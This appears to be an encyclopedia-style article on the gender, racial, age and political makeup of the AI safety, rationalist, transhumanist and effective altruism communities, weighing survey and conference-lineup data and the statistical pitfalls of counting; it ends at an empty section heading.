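# Gender and demographic diversity in the AI safety and futurist community

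## The AI safety and futurist community, and how its members are counted

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found roughly nine men for every woman among about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the attempt to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits come from the effective altruism movement. Women and non-binary people together made up a third of registered attendees at the movement's 2022 conferences, according to *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022*, a post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

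The AI safety and futurist community consists of four groups: AI safety, transhumanism, the rationalist community and effective altruism. AI safety is the research and policy work, including alignment, meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. Much of it grew out of the other three groups, which are older. The community's borders are blurry, and many people belong to several of the groups. Most members are men, most are white and most are young, but the size of each majority varies so widely between counts that a single figure is of little use unless the reader knows who did the counting and whom they missed.

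### Four overlapping movements

Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in its present sense in a 1957 essay. The Extropians, an online group of libertarian technological optimists active in the 1990s, matter most for the later history. *A double feature on the Extropians* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson among the prominent members. All eight people on its list are men, but the list does not cover the whole membership. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and its early work concerned "friendly" AI.

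The rationalist community formed around blogs. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a forum on reasoning, decision-making and AI, as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. In 2013 the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, which became a second centre for the community, and he replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Readers came for advice on thinking clearly and also found arguments about AI risk. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's leading safety researchers credit their decision to enter the field to Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction.

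People in the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find and do what helps others most. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford in 2012 as an umbrella for two existing projects, the donation-pledge group Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The movement has affected AI safety most through funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in 2011. It has since given away $7 billion, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* attributes its early interest in AI safety to its EA sympathies. Coefficient has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

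AI safety became a field of its own in the mid-2010s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned a philosophical concern into five technical problems. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes how mainstream AI researchers joined in the same years, through a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, and the Asilomar conference of January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. The field is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, though one reader objected that the count omitted dozens of organisations.

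Many AI safety researchers now belong to none of the three older movements, though the evidence for this is indirect. Transformer reports that safety has become a popular subject in university computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a large fellowship that trains AI safety researchers under mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 71% were university staff or students and 19% worked for non-profits. Two in five had three years' experience or less, so they arrived after the subject had become respectable. However, people at universities may also belong to EA, and the sample includes ethicists who might reject the safety label.

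Some critics treat the whole community as one group. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the term "TESCREAL bundle" from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who tie transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism to a second wave of eugenics. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that there is nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving this world. Regardless of this dispute, a head count has to keep the groups separate because the share of men differs between them.

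### Four kinds of count

Speaker lineups are the easiest to count because organisers publish them, and for old conferences a programme may be the only record left. The counter usually has to guess gender from names and perhaps photographs. David Nash and a co-author had the same problem with attendance lists in *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* Nash used software to label names from 2016 to 2018 as likely male or female, then corrected some by hand. Both acknowledged that they may have mislabelled some attendees, but they weren't very worried because they were working with hundreds of people.

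Software that guesses gender from names can misstate the share of women even in a large group. In a hypothetical group of 900 men and 100 women, software that gets 5% of each wrong would label 45 men as women and five women as men. It would report 140 women, or 14% of the group, when the true share is 10%. The mistakes don't cancel out because there are many more men to mislabel. In a lineup of 20 speakers, one wrong guess changes the share by five percentage points. Guessing from names also cannot identify non-binary people.

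In opt-in surveys, which anyone who sees the link may answer, people state their own gender, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. To test how much this could matter, Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the EA Survey, split the 2020 respondents by how they reached the survey. Men were 84% of those who came from LessWrong or the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit, 63% of those from local EA groups and 59% of those who followed a shared link. The overall figure of 71% therefore depends on how widely each link spread. Among respondents who did not want to hear about future surveys, 60% were men, against about 74% of the rest. If people who never respond resemble these reluctant respondents, the survey somewhat overstates the share of men.

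A survey's subject can affect who responds just as strongly. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a study of unequal treatment in the AI community, received complete responses from 482 women and 239 men. Women probably had more reason to finish the questionnaire, so the two-to-one ratio is not evidence that they outnumber men in AI. Surveys can also over-represent successful people. MATS warns that its own survey of 123 former fellows is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

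Event registrations cover everyone who signed up, including people who would not answer a survey. But registrants often skip questions about themselves, and the organiser then computes percentages from those who answered. The 2020 EA Survey shows how much missing answers can affect the result. Rethink Priorities knew the gender of only 1,575 of its 2,056 respondents, and 71% of those 1,575 were men. The share of men among all respondents would be 78% if everyone else was a man and 54% if no one else was. Neither extreme is plausible. If 60% of the others were men, as among the reluctant respondents, the overall share would be 68%. Registration figures also depend on the categories the organiser chose. CEA's 33% combines women and non-binary people, so it is an upper limit for women alone.

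Programme applications show who wants to enter the field, including those it turns away, but the same person can apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 round, or 26%, had applied before. Adding several rounds together counts these people more than once, and the form asked only whether they had applied before, not in which round.

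Repeat applicants can distort success rates too. Mentors placed 15.2% of returning applicants on their ranked lists, against 6.2% of first-timers. If 30% of the men in a round were returning but only 20% of the women, and mentors treated both sexes alike, 8.9% of the men and 8.0% of the women would reach the lists. A reader who did not know about the returning applicants could easily mistake that gap for bias.

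### Reference pools, ratios and shares

Even an accurate share means little without a reference pool to compare it with. For example, a hypothetical research institute has 50 staff, ten of them women, and hires people with doctorates in machine learning. Women hold 20% of those doctorates, so the institute looks balanced against that pool. But 200 of the 500 people who applied for its posts, or 40%, were women, so it has half as many women as one would expect from its applicants. The first comparison suggests that the imbalance arose years earlier, in schools and universities, and the second suggests that it arose in the institute's own hiring, so choosing a pool involves a guess about the cause.

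The choice of comparison group matters just as much with real data, because surveys of AI researchers disagree about how many are women. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 10.4% of the 502 researchers who answered the gender question were women. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), which also surveyed linguists and neuroscientists, the figure was about 25%. A share of one woman in ten among alignment researchers is close to the first figure but less than half the second. The comparison group also matters for age. Most of the alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed were under 30, which is less striking given that 68% of the AI researchers in the 10.4% sample were 35 or younger.

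Writers on the subject often give a ratio of men to women instead of a percentage. The percentage of women is the women's part of the ratio divided by the sum of both parts. At nine to one, women are one part in ten, or 10%, not one in nine (11%), which is a common mistake. Two to one is 33%, and four to one is 20%.

This arithmetic excludes people of other genders and people who gave no answer. Berg and colleagues describe the same sample both as 84% male and as having about nine men for every woman. If both figures are right, women were about 9% of the sample, and the ratio excludes the remaining 7%.

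### Which differences the counts capture

All of these figures concern demographic diversity, meaning variety in gender, race, age or nationality. They do not cover cognitive diversity, which is variety in knowledge, methods and ways of approaching a problem. A group can have either kind without the other. For example, five men of the same age from the same town may include a lawyer, a physicist and a historian. A team from five continents may have learned the same methods in one doctoral programme.

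People inside AI safety who complain that the field is too uniform often mean that its members think alike. *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, found close-knit networks and shared jargon that risked creating an intellectual monoculture, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Commenters made a similar complaint about *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), which polled 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. One thought that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed clusters with distinct views, including academic machine learning, MIRI, the Pause AI campaign and Anthropic, and proposed judging intellectual diversity by whether the sharpest critics from each cluster were invited, a test that an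 all-male group could pass.

Demographic traits are easier to ask about, but researchers measure some better than others. Gender and age have the best data. Most surveys include both and use categories that change little from year to year, although more than a fifth of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey did not give their age.

Race is much harder to count. For its 2022 conferences, CEA collected race data only through free-text boxes, and assistants sorted each answer by hand. The meaning of its headline category, people of colour, varies somewhat between the countries where the conferences took place. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that race data is missing for many applicants in one recent round, and that most racial groups are too small for firm conclusions.

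Country is ambiguous in a different way, since it can mean where people were born, where they live or where their employer is based. Respondents to the survey in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* mostly worked in north-western Europe and North America but came from a wider range of places, so counting them by workplace would understate their diversity.

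Surveys rarely cover disability or class. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* is one of the few surveys of AI researchers to ask about disability, and 92 respondents reported one while 638 did not. That is about one in eight of those who answered, but the survey's subject probably attracted people who had experienced unequal treatment, so the figure does not carry over to AI safety. Income is the nearest substitute for data on class, but it is a bad one. In the 2020 EA Survey, people who came through local groups had a median income of $14,000, but half of them were students, whose income is almost useless as a measure of family background.

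## Who speaks and takes part in futurist and rationalist circles

In 2009 the organisers of the Singularity Summit published a speaker list with no women. The Summit, run by the organisation that is now MIRI, was a conference about the singularity, a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. The list drew much criticism, and the final lineup had one woman among 25 speakers, according to Mike Treder's *Women, Men, Logic, and Emotion* (2009).

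Treder, a managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to transhumanism, included his own institute in his criticism. Of its nearly 1,000 Facebook fans, 71% were men, 27% were women and 2% were unknown. Four of its 15 fellows and four of its 12 interns were women. Treder thought such figures were typical of futurist and science fiction gatherings, and wondered whether upbringing or evolution explained them.

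Men are the majority in all four counts, but by very different margins. There were 24 men for every woman on the Summit's stage and fewer than three among the IEET's fans. Becoming a fan of a Facebook page takes almost no effort, so the 27% describes people with a mild interest in the subject. The institute chose its own fellows and interns, and with only 15 fellows, replacing one man with a woman would have raised women's share by almost seven percentage points. A membership survey of a transhumanist association would be better evidence than any of these counts.

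### One woman in 25

Whether the Summit's lineup needs a special explanation depends on how many women one would expect by luck. Suppose the organisers had drawn 25 names at random from a large pool in which a share *p* are women. The chance of drawing exactly *k* women is given by the binomial formula:

C(25, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(25 − *k*)

Here C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 25 places go to women. There is one way to have no women and there are 25 ways to have exactly one, so the chance of at most one woman is:

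(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴

For a pool with 10% women, the first term is 0.072 and the second is 0.199, which add up to 27%. The chance falls quickly as the share of women in the pool rises.

| Women in the pool | Women expected among 25 speakers | Chance of at most one woman |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.75 | 83% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 27% |
| 15% | 3.75 | 9% |
| 20% | 5 | 3% |
| 27% | 6.75 | 0.4% |

If the speakers were drawn from the IEET's Facebook fans, a lineup this male would occur about once in 250 conferences, and luck would be a poor explanation. The first row uses LessWrong's readers, 3% of whom were women in a survey that May. A lineup this male would be normal if the speakers were drawn from that group. LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, had also founded the organisation behind the Summit, so the site's readers were probably closer to the organisers' circle than the IEET's fans were.

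Conferences do not really draw their speakers from either group as a whole, because organisers want people who have built, discovered or written something. Engineers might be a better comparison. Treder quotes a National Science Foundation figure that women make up less than 20% of American engineering graduates, which would put the chance somewhat above 3%. But many speakers at such an event are not engineers, and senior engineers in 2009 had graduated when the share was lower.

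A critic and an organiser can agree on how many speakers were women and still disagree about the lineup. A critic who compares the lineup with the wider futurist public will conclude that the organisers overlooked women, while an organiser who compares it with the active community will reply that it reflected that community. That reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because women may be scarce in the community partly because of how people were invited to take part in earlier years.

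Organisers also invite people they know, who suggest people they know, and friends tend to be of the same sex, so the selections are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose the 25 speakers had come as five groups of five friends, each group all male or all female. With 20% women in the pool, the chance of having no women would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the speakers had been drawn independently, the chance of having at most one woman would be only 3%. Clustering therefore makes a lopsided lineup much less surprising, but no fairer, since inviting through male friendships may be what the critics object to.

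If the organisers added the one woman because of the criticism, the first list is better evidence of how they chose than the final one. Assuming the first list had 24 names, the chance of it including no women by luck is 8% if the pool was 10% women and 0.5% if it was 20%, which makes the evidence against luck several times stronger than the final list does.

On the other hand, people remember the 2009 Summit because its lineup was extreme. If 20 conferences of the same size each drew speakers at random from a pool with 20% women, there would be a 43% chance that at least one had no more than one woman. A conference that caused a row will usually have an improbable lineup, so a count of every event in a given year is better evidence.

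### Lineups at general AI conferences

For the South China Morning Post article *Why missing women's voices at AI conferences should spark concern*, the freelance journalist Melissa Zhu searched Google for AI conferences held in person in Asia in 2023 and 2024, found 21, and counted by hand the men and women she could identify in each lineup. Women were less than 30% of the speakers at 20 of the 21 conferences, and less than 15% at more than half. Two smaller events had no women speakers. Only the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, an academic meeting, came close to equal numbers of men and women.

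Some of the lineups Zhu describes are large enough to compare with the share of women in the AI workforce, which the World Economic Forum puts at about 30%. The last column shows how many women each lineup would have had at that share.

| Event | Speakers counted | Women | Share | Women expected at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Summit, 2009 | 25 | 1 | 4% | 7.5 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai, July 2023 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 6 |
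| Big Data & AI World, Singapore, October 2023 | 89 | 11 | 12% | 27 |
| Teamz Web3 Summit, Tokyo, May 2023 | 82 | 13 | 16% | 25 |
| International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Macau, August 2023 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 3 |

The Singapore lineup is stronger evidence than the Shanghai one, even though Singapore's share of women is more than twice as high, because a result from 89 speakers is less likely to be due to chance. That many random draws from a pool with 30% women would include 11 or fewer women less than once in a thousand tries. The Macau result is weaker than it looks because that lineup had only nine speakers. Nine random draws from the same pool would include five or more women about one time in ten, so one such lineup among 21 is not very surprising.

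The choice of comparison group matters here too. Women made up 10.4% of the AI researchers surveyed for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. At that share, one would expect nine women in Singapore, and there were 11. However, trade shows such as Big Data & AI World book many executives and salespeople, so a survey of researchers is not an obvious comparison for them either.

Zhu acknowledges that the list of events is not comprehensive and that names and appearances are imperfect guides to gender. Zhu also had to assume that every listed speaker existed. A software conference called DevTernity had just collapsed because its lineup included an invented woman, whom the organiser described as a "demo person" left over from a test website. The 2024 events had not yet taken place when Zhu counted their speakers, so their lineups may have changed afterwards, as the Summit's did between its first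 list and its last.

Even with these caveats, the count makes the Summit look less unusual. China's largest AI event had almost the same share of women on its list fourteen years later, when AI was a mainstream industry. The Summit's share, one woman in 25, is within the range for AI events, though at the low end. The comparison cannot show whether AI safety conferences in 2026 do better or worse than AI conferences in general, because these lineups are three years old and mostly commercial.

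Women and non-binary people were a third of those registered for effective altruism's 2022 conferences, but that figure counts attendees, and speakers can be more or less male than their audience. For the rationalist community, there is much better evidence about ordinary participants than about speakers.

### The LessWrong census

LessWrong has surveyed its users since a few months after it opened. An organiser posts a link on the site, usually in November or December, and anyone who sees it may answer. Turnout rose from 166 in May 2009 to 3,083 in May 2016, according to the list in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Turnout has since recovered a little.

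The early surveys had a single question with "male", "female" and a few other answers. From 2012 they had separate questions on sex and gender, and by 2024 the sex question explicitly specified sex assigned at birth. The gender question separates cisgender women, who were assigned female at birth, from transgender women, who were not. The last column below adds the two groups where figures for both exist.

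| Census | Respondents | Female, by the sex question | Women, by the gender question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 3.0% | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 8.4% | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 11.9% | – |
| 2022 | 186 | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| 2023 | 558 | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 8.4% | 11.7% |

Chance alone would rarely produce the first jump in the share of women. Five women answered the survey in 2009 and 92 in 2011. Scott Alexander, in *2011 Survey Results*, called the site "abysmally male-dominated" but noted that the share of women had almost tripled. The share kept rising through 2014, when 179 of the 1,503 respondents in *2014 Survey Results* were female.

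After that, any trend is hard to see. The 11.5% in *2022 Survey Results* comes from 21 people. Even if respondents were a random sample of LessWrong's users, the true share could easily have been between 8% and 17%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 6% to 12%. The data are compatible with a share that has stayed near 10% since 2012, although comparing only the two latest censuses might suggest that women were leaving, and comparing 2011 with 2024 might suggest that nothing had changed in 13 years.

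Whether respondents are counted by sex assigned at birth or by gender matters more in the recent surveys than it did in 2012. In 2024, 23 respondents had been assigned female at birth, while 32 of 273, or nearly 12%, were women (18 cisgender and 14 transgender). Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about gender, so the 12% figure is the one to compare with them. The two measures gave almost the same result in 2012 because a much smaller share of respondents were transgender women, 1.3% compared with 5.1% in 2024.

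These surveys are all opt-in, and the people who answer are unusually keen. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses came in the first week. In 2023 the organiser asked podcasts and chat groups to spread the link, but about three-quarters of respondents still came from LessWrong itself and a sixth from Discord, a chat service. Some people close to the community have never been counted because they know other members from meetups and rarely visit the site. If women are more common at meetups than online, as they are in local effective altruism groups, the census understates their share of the wider community.

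Men made up 84% of people who reached the 2020 EA Survey through LessWrong or the Slate Star Codex forum, slightly below the 87% to 92% recorded in LessWrong's own censuses since 2011. But those who followed the link had at least some interest in effective altruism, whose members are less heavily male. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents also considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta".

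Women may be even scarcer among the people who write most. LessWrong users earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts and comments. In the 2012 survey, about 107 respondents had at least 1,000 points, and 7.4% of them were women, compared with 10.1% of all respondents. The difference may be due to chance, since it amounts to eight women instead of an expected eleven. Women in the survey had also been around for an average of 21 months, compared with 39 for men, so they had had less time to collect points. This gap may mean that more women had begun to join, or that women who joined tended to leave sooner.

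The census also includes a few people from the older futurist movements, but too few to describe those groups or estimate what share of them are women. Since 2009, LessWrong has asked about cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In the *2022 Survey Results*, five respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, while 43 said they would like to but had not got around to it. One respondent wrote in transhumanism as a community they belonged to.

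The next census, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), ran from December 2025 until early January 2026. Its organiser, who also works on rationalist meetups, describes the demographic questions as the best available view of who uses the site. They come near the beginning, and people could answer them in five minutes, leave the rest blank and submit. This is a sensible design for a head count, because requiring the whole questionnaire would skew the sample towards people willing to complete a long one.

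### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers a much larger survey, run by Scott Alexander on his blog. It had 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let Alexander publish their answers. On the question about sex, 87.8% were male, 12.1% female and 0.1% other. With a sample this large, the margin of error due to chance is less than one percentage point in either direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no newer survey results up to the spring of 2026.

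Subscribers receive the Astral Codex Ten survey by email, so it probably reaches more casual readers than the LessWrong census, which people have to come across on the site. The results are still almost the same. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be, because nearly half of the respondents to the 2022 LessWrong census had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

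Both are surveys of readers, and anyone can read a blog. Nobody selects the readers of Astral Codex Ten, so women are already only about one in eight before any employer, fellowship or conference organiser in the field makes a decision. Readers find blogs through friends, links and other blogs, and may do so mostly within groups of men, so the low share doesn't show that women dislike the subject.

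### Race, age, country and politics

The share of white respondents to LessWrong's surveys has fallen, while the share of women has stayed roughly the same. In 2009, 94% of those who gave their race were white. In 2012, when Hispanic respondents had their own category, 85% were non-Hispanic white, and in 2024, 78% were. Most of the others are Asian, Hispanic or of mixed or unlisted background. Four respondents were black in 2011 and four in 2024, though the 2024 survey was only a quarter of the size.

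A larger share of Astral Codex Ten readers are white (87%), while 3% are East Asian and 0.6% are black. Among American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey, 70% were white and 18% black. The comparison is loose because many readers live outside the United States, in countries with few black residents. About half of LessWrong's respondents are American (49% in 2024 and 55% in 2012), and most of the rest come from Britain, Canada, Australia and continental Europe. Three of the 274 people who named a country in 2024 named India, which has a very large software industry.

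LessWrong's users are young, but their mean age rose from 27 in both 2009 and 2011 to 32 in 2024. If the same people had stayed, the mean would have risen by 15 years since 2009 instead of five, so younger readers must have replaced many of the original ones. The mean age in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey was 37.6. The median in the public data is exactly 40 because Astral Codex Ten rounded ages to the nearest ten years to protect people's privacy.

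Conservatives are even rarer than women. They were 4% of the LessWrong survey respondents who chose a political label in 2009, 3% in 2011 and 5% in 2024. Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, at 45%, when the transhumanist and economist readers of Overcoming Bias had just moved to LessWrong. By 2024 they had fallen to 28%, behind liberals at 36%, while social democrats were at 18%. The organisers have added and renamed labels several times, so small shifts mean little, but conservatives have been nearly absent under every version of the question.

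The blog's readers lean the same way. In the 2025 survey, 65% identified with the Democratic Party and 10% with the Republicans, compared with 28% and 26% in the General Social Survey, where 44% were independent. The share of readers with a favourable view of Donald Trump rose from 4.3% to 7.4% after his election victory. Alexander was also surprised that respondents were much more lenient about crime than the people who comment on his posts, many of whom seemed to want harsher punishment. Eighty-six per cent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The most vocal participants can evidently be a poor guide to the community's politics.

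The share of LessWrong respondents who worked in or studied AI rose from 4% (43 people) in 2011 to 15% (41 people in a much smaller sample) in 2024, when another 42% were in other kinds of computing. Women are a minority in those professions too, so comparing LessWrong with the general population exaggerates how unusual its gender ratio is. The ratio is not unusual compared with the survey in which 10.4% of AI researchers were women.

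## Who works on AI safety today

Women are about as scarce among alignment researchers as among LessWrong's readers. Berg and colleagues at AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers in early 2024 and found a ratio of nine men to one woman. They also surveyed effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company's write-up of both surveys, reports that nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. AE Studio donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

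### Alignment researchers in 2024

Of the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered, about 60% had been involved for less than two years, though 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. About 55% identified as progressive to some extent, and four people identified as conservative.

The ratio is based on only about a dozen women. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, the true share of women could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

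The respondents were not a random sample. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, so the survey probably reached between a fifth and two-fifths of its intended population. If there were 400 researchers in early 2024, including 60 women, response rates of 20% among women and 31% among men would have produced roughly the same survey result, even though the true share of women was 15% rather than 9%.

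Researchers who never visited LessWrong or the EA Forum were unlikely to see the form. Respondents named employers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profits Redwood Research and METR. Nobody named Google DeepMind, which has a large safety team, but the employer question was optional, so some of its staff may have taken the survey.

The nine-to-one ratio also covers only technical researchers. Of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 estimate, 500 are in other work, such as policy. If one in ten of the technical workers were women and one in three of the rest, women would make up about a fifth of the whole field. The one-in-three figure comes from AE Studio's data on effective altruists and may be wrong for policy staff, but applying the nine-to-one ratio to the whole field assumes that non-technical workers are just as likely to be male as technical ones.

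### Effective altruists

AE Studio's other sample had about 250 people, with two men for every woman. Most were over 30, about 80% were progressive, and two people were conservative. The much larger EA Survey of 2024 had 2.6 men for every woman. Around 70% of its respondents leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

AE Studio's sample has a higher share of women than the EA Survey's partly because it left out technical alignment researchers, most of whom are men, but this can't account for much of the difference. If a tenth of effective altruists did technical alignment work, including them would lower women's share from 33% to 31%, still above the 28% implied by the EA Survey's ratio. The rest of the difference probably comes from who happened to see and answer each survey.

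The two surveys also disagreed about which causes are most promising. Effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk. A member of the EA Survey's team objected, in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that highly engaged respondents to the EA Survey had the opposite priorities. AE Studio had described its own sample as almost entirely highly engaged, so engagement could not explain the difference. This disagreement is a reason to trust the EA Survey more on demographics too, since it has about eight times as many respondents.

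The EA Survey has run since 2014, longer than any other record of who belongs to these movements except LessWrong's census. The percentages below leave out people who skipped the question.

| Survey | People who gave their gender | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 22.5% | – | 25 |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 26.1% | 88.5% | – |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 |
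| 2022 | 3,245 | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

Women have made up between 26% and 30% of respondents since 2017, with no clear trend. The share who were non-binary or described their gender in their own words rose from 1.6% in 2014 to 4.9% in 2024. Respondents have also become older and less white. The rise in age is consistent with a fall in the share of undergraduates, from 17.7% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

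The share of women fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But the number of people who gave their gender also fell by 41% between the two surveys, with 39% fewer men and 47% fewer women. The same drop would have appeared if the movement's membership had stayed the same and women had stopped answering the survey at a slightly higher rate than men.

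No one knows the true composition of the movement, so the survey team has no benchmark for correcting its sample. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 23% of respondents in 2020 reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, 20% through the EA Forum, 15% through local groups and 11% through an email to people who had taken an earlier survey. Some of these routes bring in far more men than others, so if one newsletter omits the survey link, the resulting change in the sample can look like a demographic trend.

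The team has shown how to get around part of this problem, though for politics rather than gender. The share of respondents who chose "left" fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suggested that many leftists had quit the movement after its scandals. More than 90% of respondents in both years had logged in or given an email address, so the team could track individuals across the two surveys. People on the left in 2022 were about as likely to be missing from the 2024 survey (77%) as those on the centre left (73%) or in the centre (74%). Of the 228 people on the left who answered again, 61 had moved to the centre left. Most of the change therefore seems to come from people relabelling themselves. People on the right and centre right were missing somewhat more often, at 83% and 85%, but there were fewer than 80 of them to begin with.

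The sample is also unstable, since about three-quarters of the people who answered in 2022 could not be found among the 2024 respondents. Presumably some had left effective altruism and others had skipped a long questionnaire, but the data do not show who did which.

The survey has a little evidence on class, which the other counts almost entirely leave out. Of the 1,652 people who named a university in 2024, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. Oxford accounted for 4.7% of respondents. In 2020, relatively few respondents reported financial or employment instability in childhood. Both results suggest comfortable backgrounds, but the movement has recruited heavily at Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard, which would raise the share from top-25 universities whatever students' parents earned.

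Effective altruists who choose research are more heavily male than the rest. In 2024, 20.2% of men and 14% of women gave research as their main career strategy, while women more often chose building organisations or communities. Given the numbers of men and women in the survey, those rates imply that women are about 21% of those who chose research. That is about twice women's share in alignment, but closer to it than their share of the movement overall is.

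### Conference registrations

In CEA's registration data from about 18 months of events around 2020 and 2021, women and non-binary people made up 32% to 40% of attendees, depending on the event, and people who were not white made up 27% to 49%. Both groups made up smaller shares of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, at just under 30% and 18.5% respectively.

One possible reason is that CEA, which turns away some applicants to its main conferences, selected for diversity. A CEA staff member replied that the organisation used no demographic quotas and that applicants and attendees were broadly similar. The staff member thought conferences attract newer members who are planning their careers, and that newer members are more diverse. At one event, EA Global: Reconnect, 46% of survey respondents had not engaged seriously with effective altruism before 2018.

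The EA Survey's team doubted that attendees were newer than its own respondents and thought age was a better explanation. At every event, at least 83% of attendees were between 18 and 35, and at one event 96% were. Students in the survey were slightly more likely than other respondents to be women and slightly less likely to be white. But such a small difference could hardly raise the non-white share from 18.5% to 49%, even if every attendee were a student, so the events must also have drawn on different groups of people.

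In the latest round of a mentoring network for women, trans and non-binary people, 40% of the 120 participants were people of colour. This was a higher share than in the EA Survey, and the network's founder wondered whether the survey was missing people. The survey's team pointed out that diversity was part of the network's mission, so its members were unlikely to resemble the movement as a whole. The team also checked whether the survey's figure depended on how people had found the survey. People who were not exclusively white made up between 17% and 28% of respondents from every source except an email to organisers of local groups, where they made up 36%. Many of those organisers run groups in countries where most people are not white.

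Conference registrations are better evidence about people who attend to look for a career, a group from which many AI safety organisations recruit, while the survey is better evidence about the wider membership, including people who donate but never go to a conference.

### The missing figures for 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published figures on the gender, race or age of staff across the AI safety field in 2025 or 2026. The estimate of the field's size comes from a list of organisations and does not break staff down by these traits.

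Data on senior leaders are no better. The February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit on existential risk covered when human-level AI would arrive, how likely catastrophe was and where money should go, but its published results do not include respondents' gender or race. AE Studio's survey included too few leaders to provide a reliable estimate. About 22 respondents (18%) were leaders, and if women were as likely to lead as men, only two of the 22 would be women, so one more or one fewer would change the result by half.

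An automated classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019 labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. There is no count of their authors, and no estimate of the share of women among them seems to exist. Someone could now make one from the authors' names, though guessing gender from names introduces errors. There also seem to be no demographic figures for introductory AI safety courses, or for any fellowship except MATS.

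The 2024 ratio may well be out of date, because the field has grown quickly and newcomers appeared less heavily male in MATS's figures at the time. But a change in who joins the field shifts the overall ratio slowly. If a field of 400 researchers, 40 of them women, gained 200 newcomers, a quarter of them women, and nobody left, the share of women would rise from 10% to 15%.

### Women in the wider AI workforce

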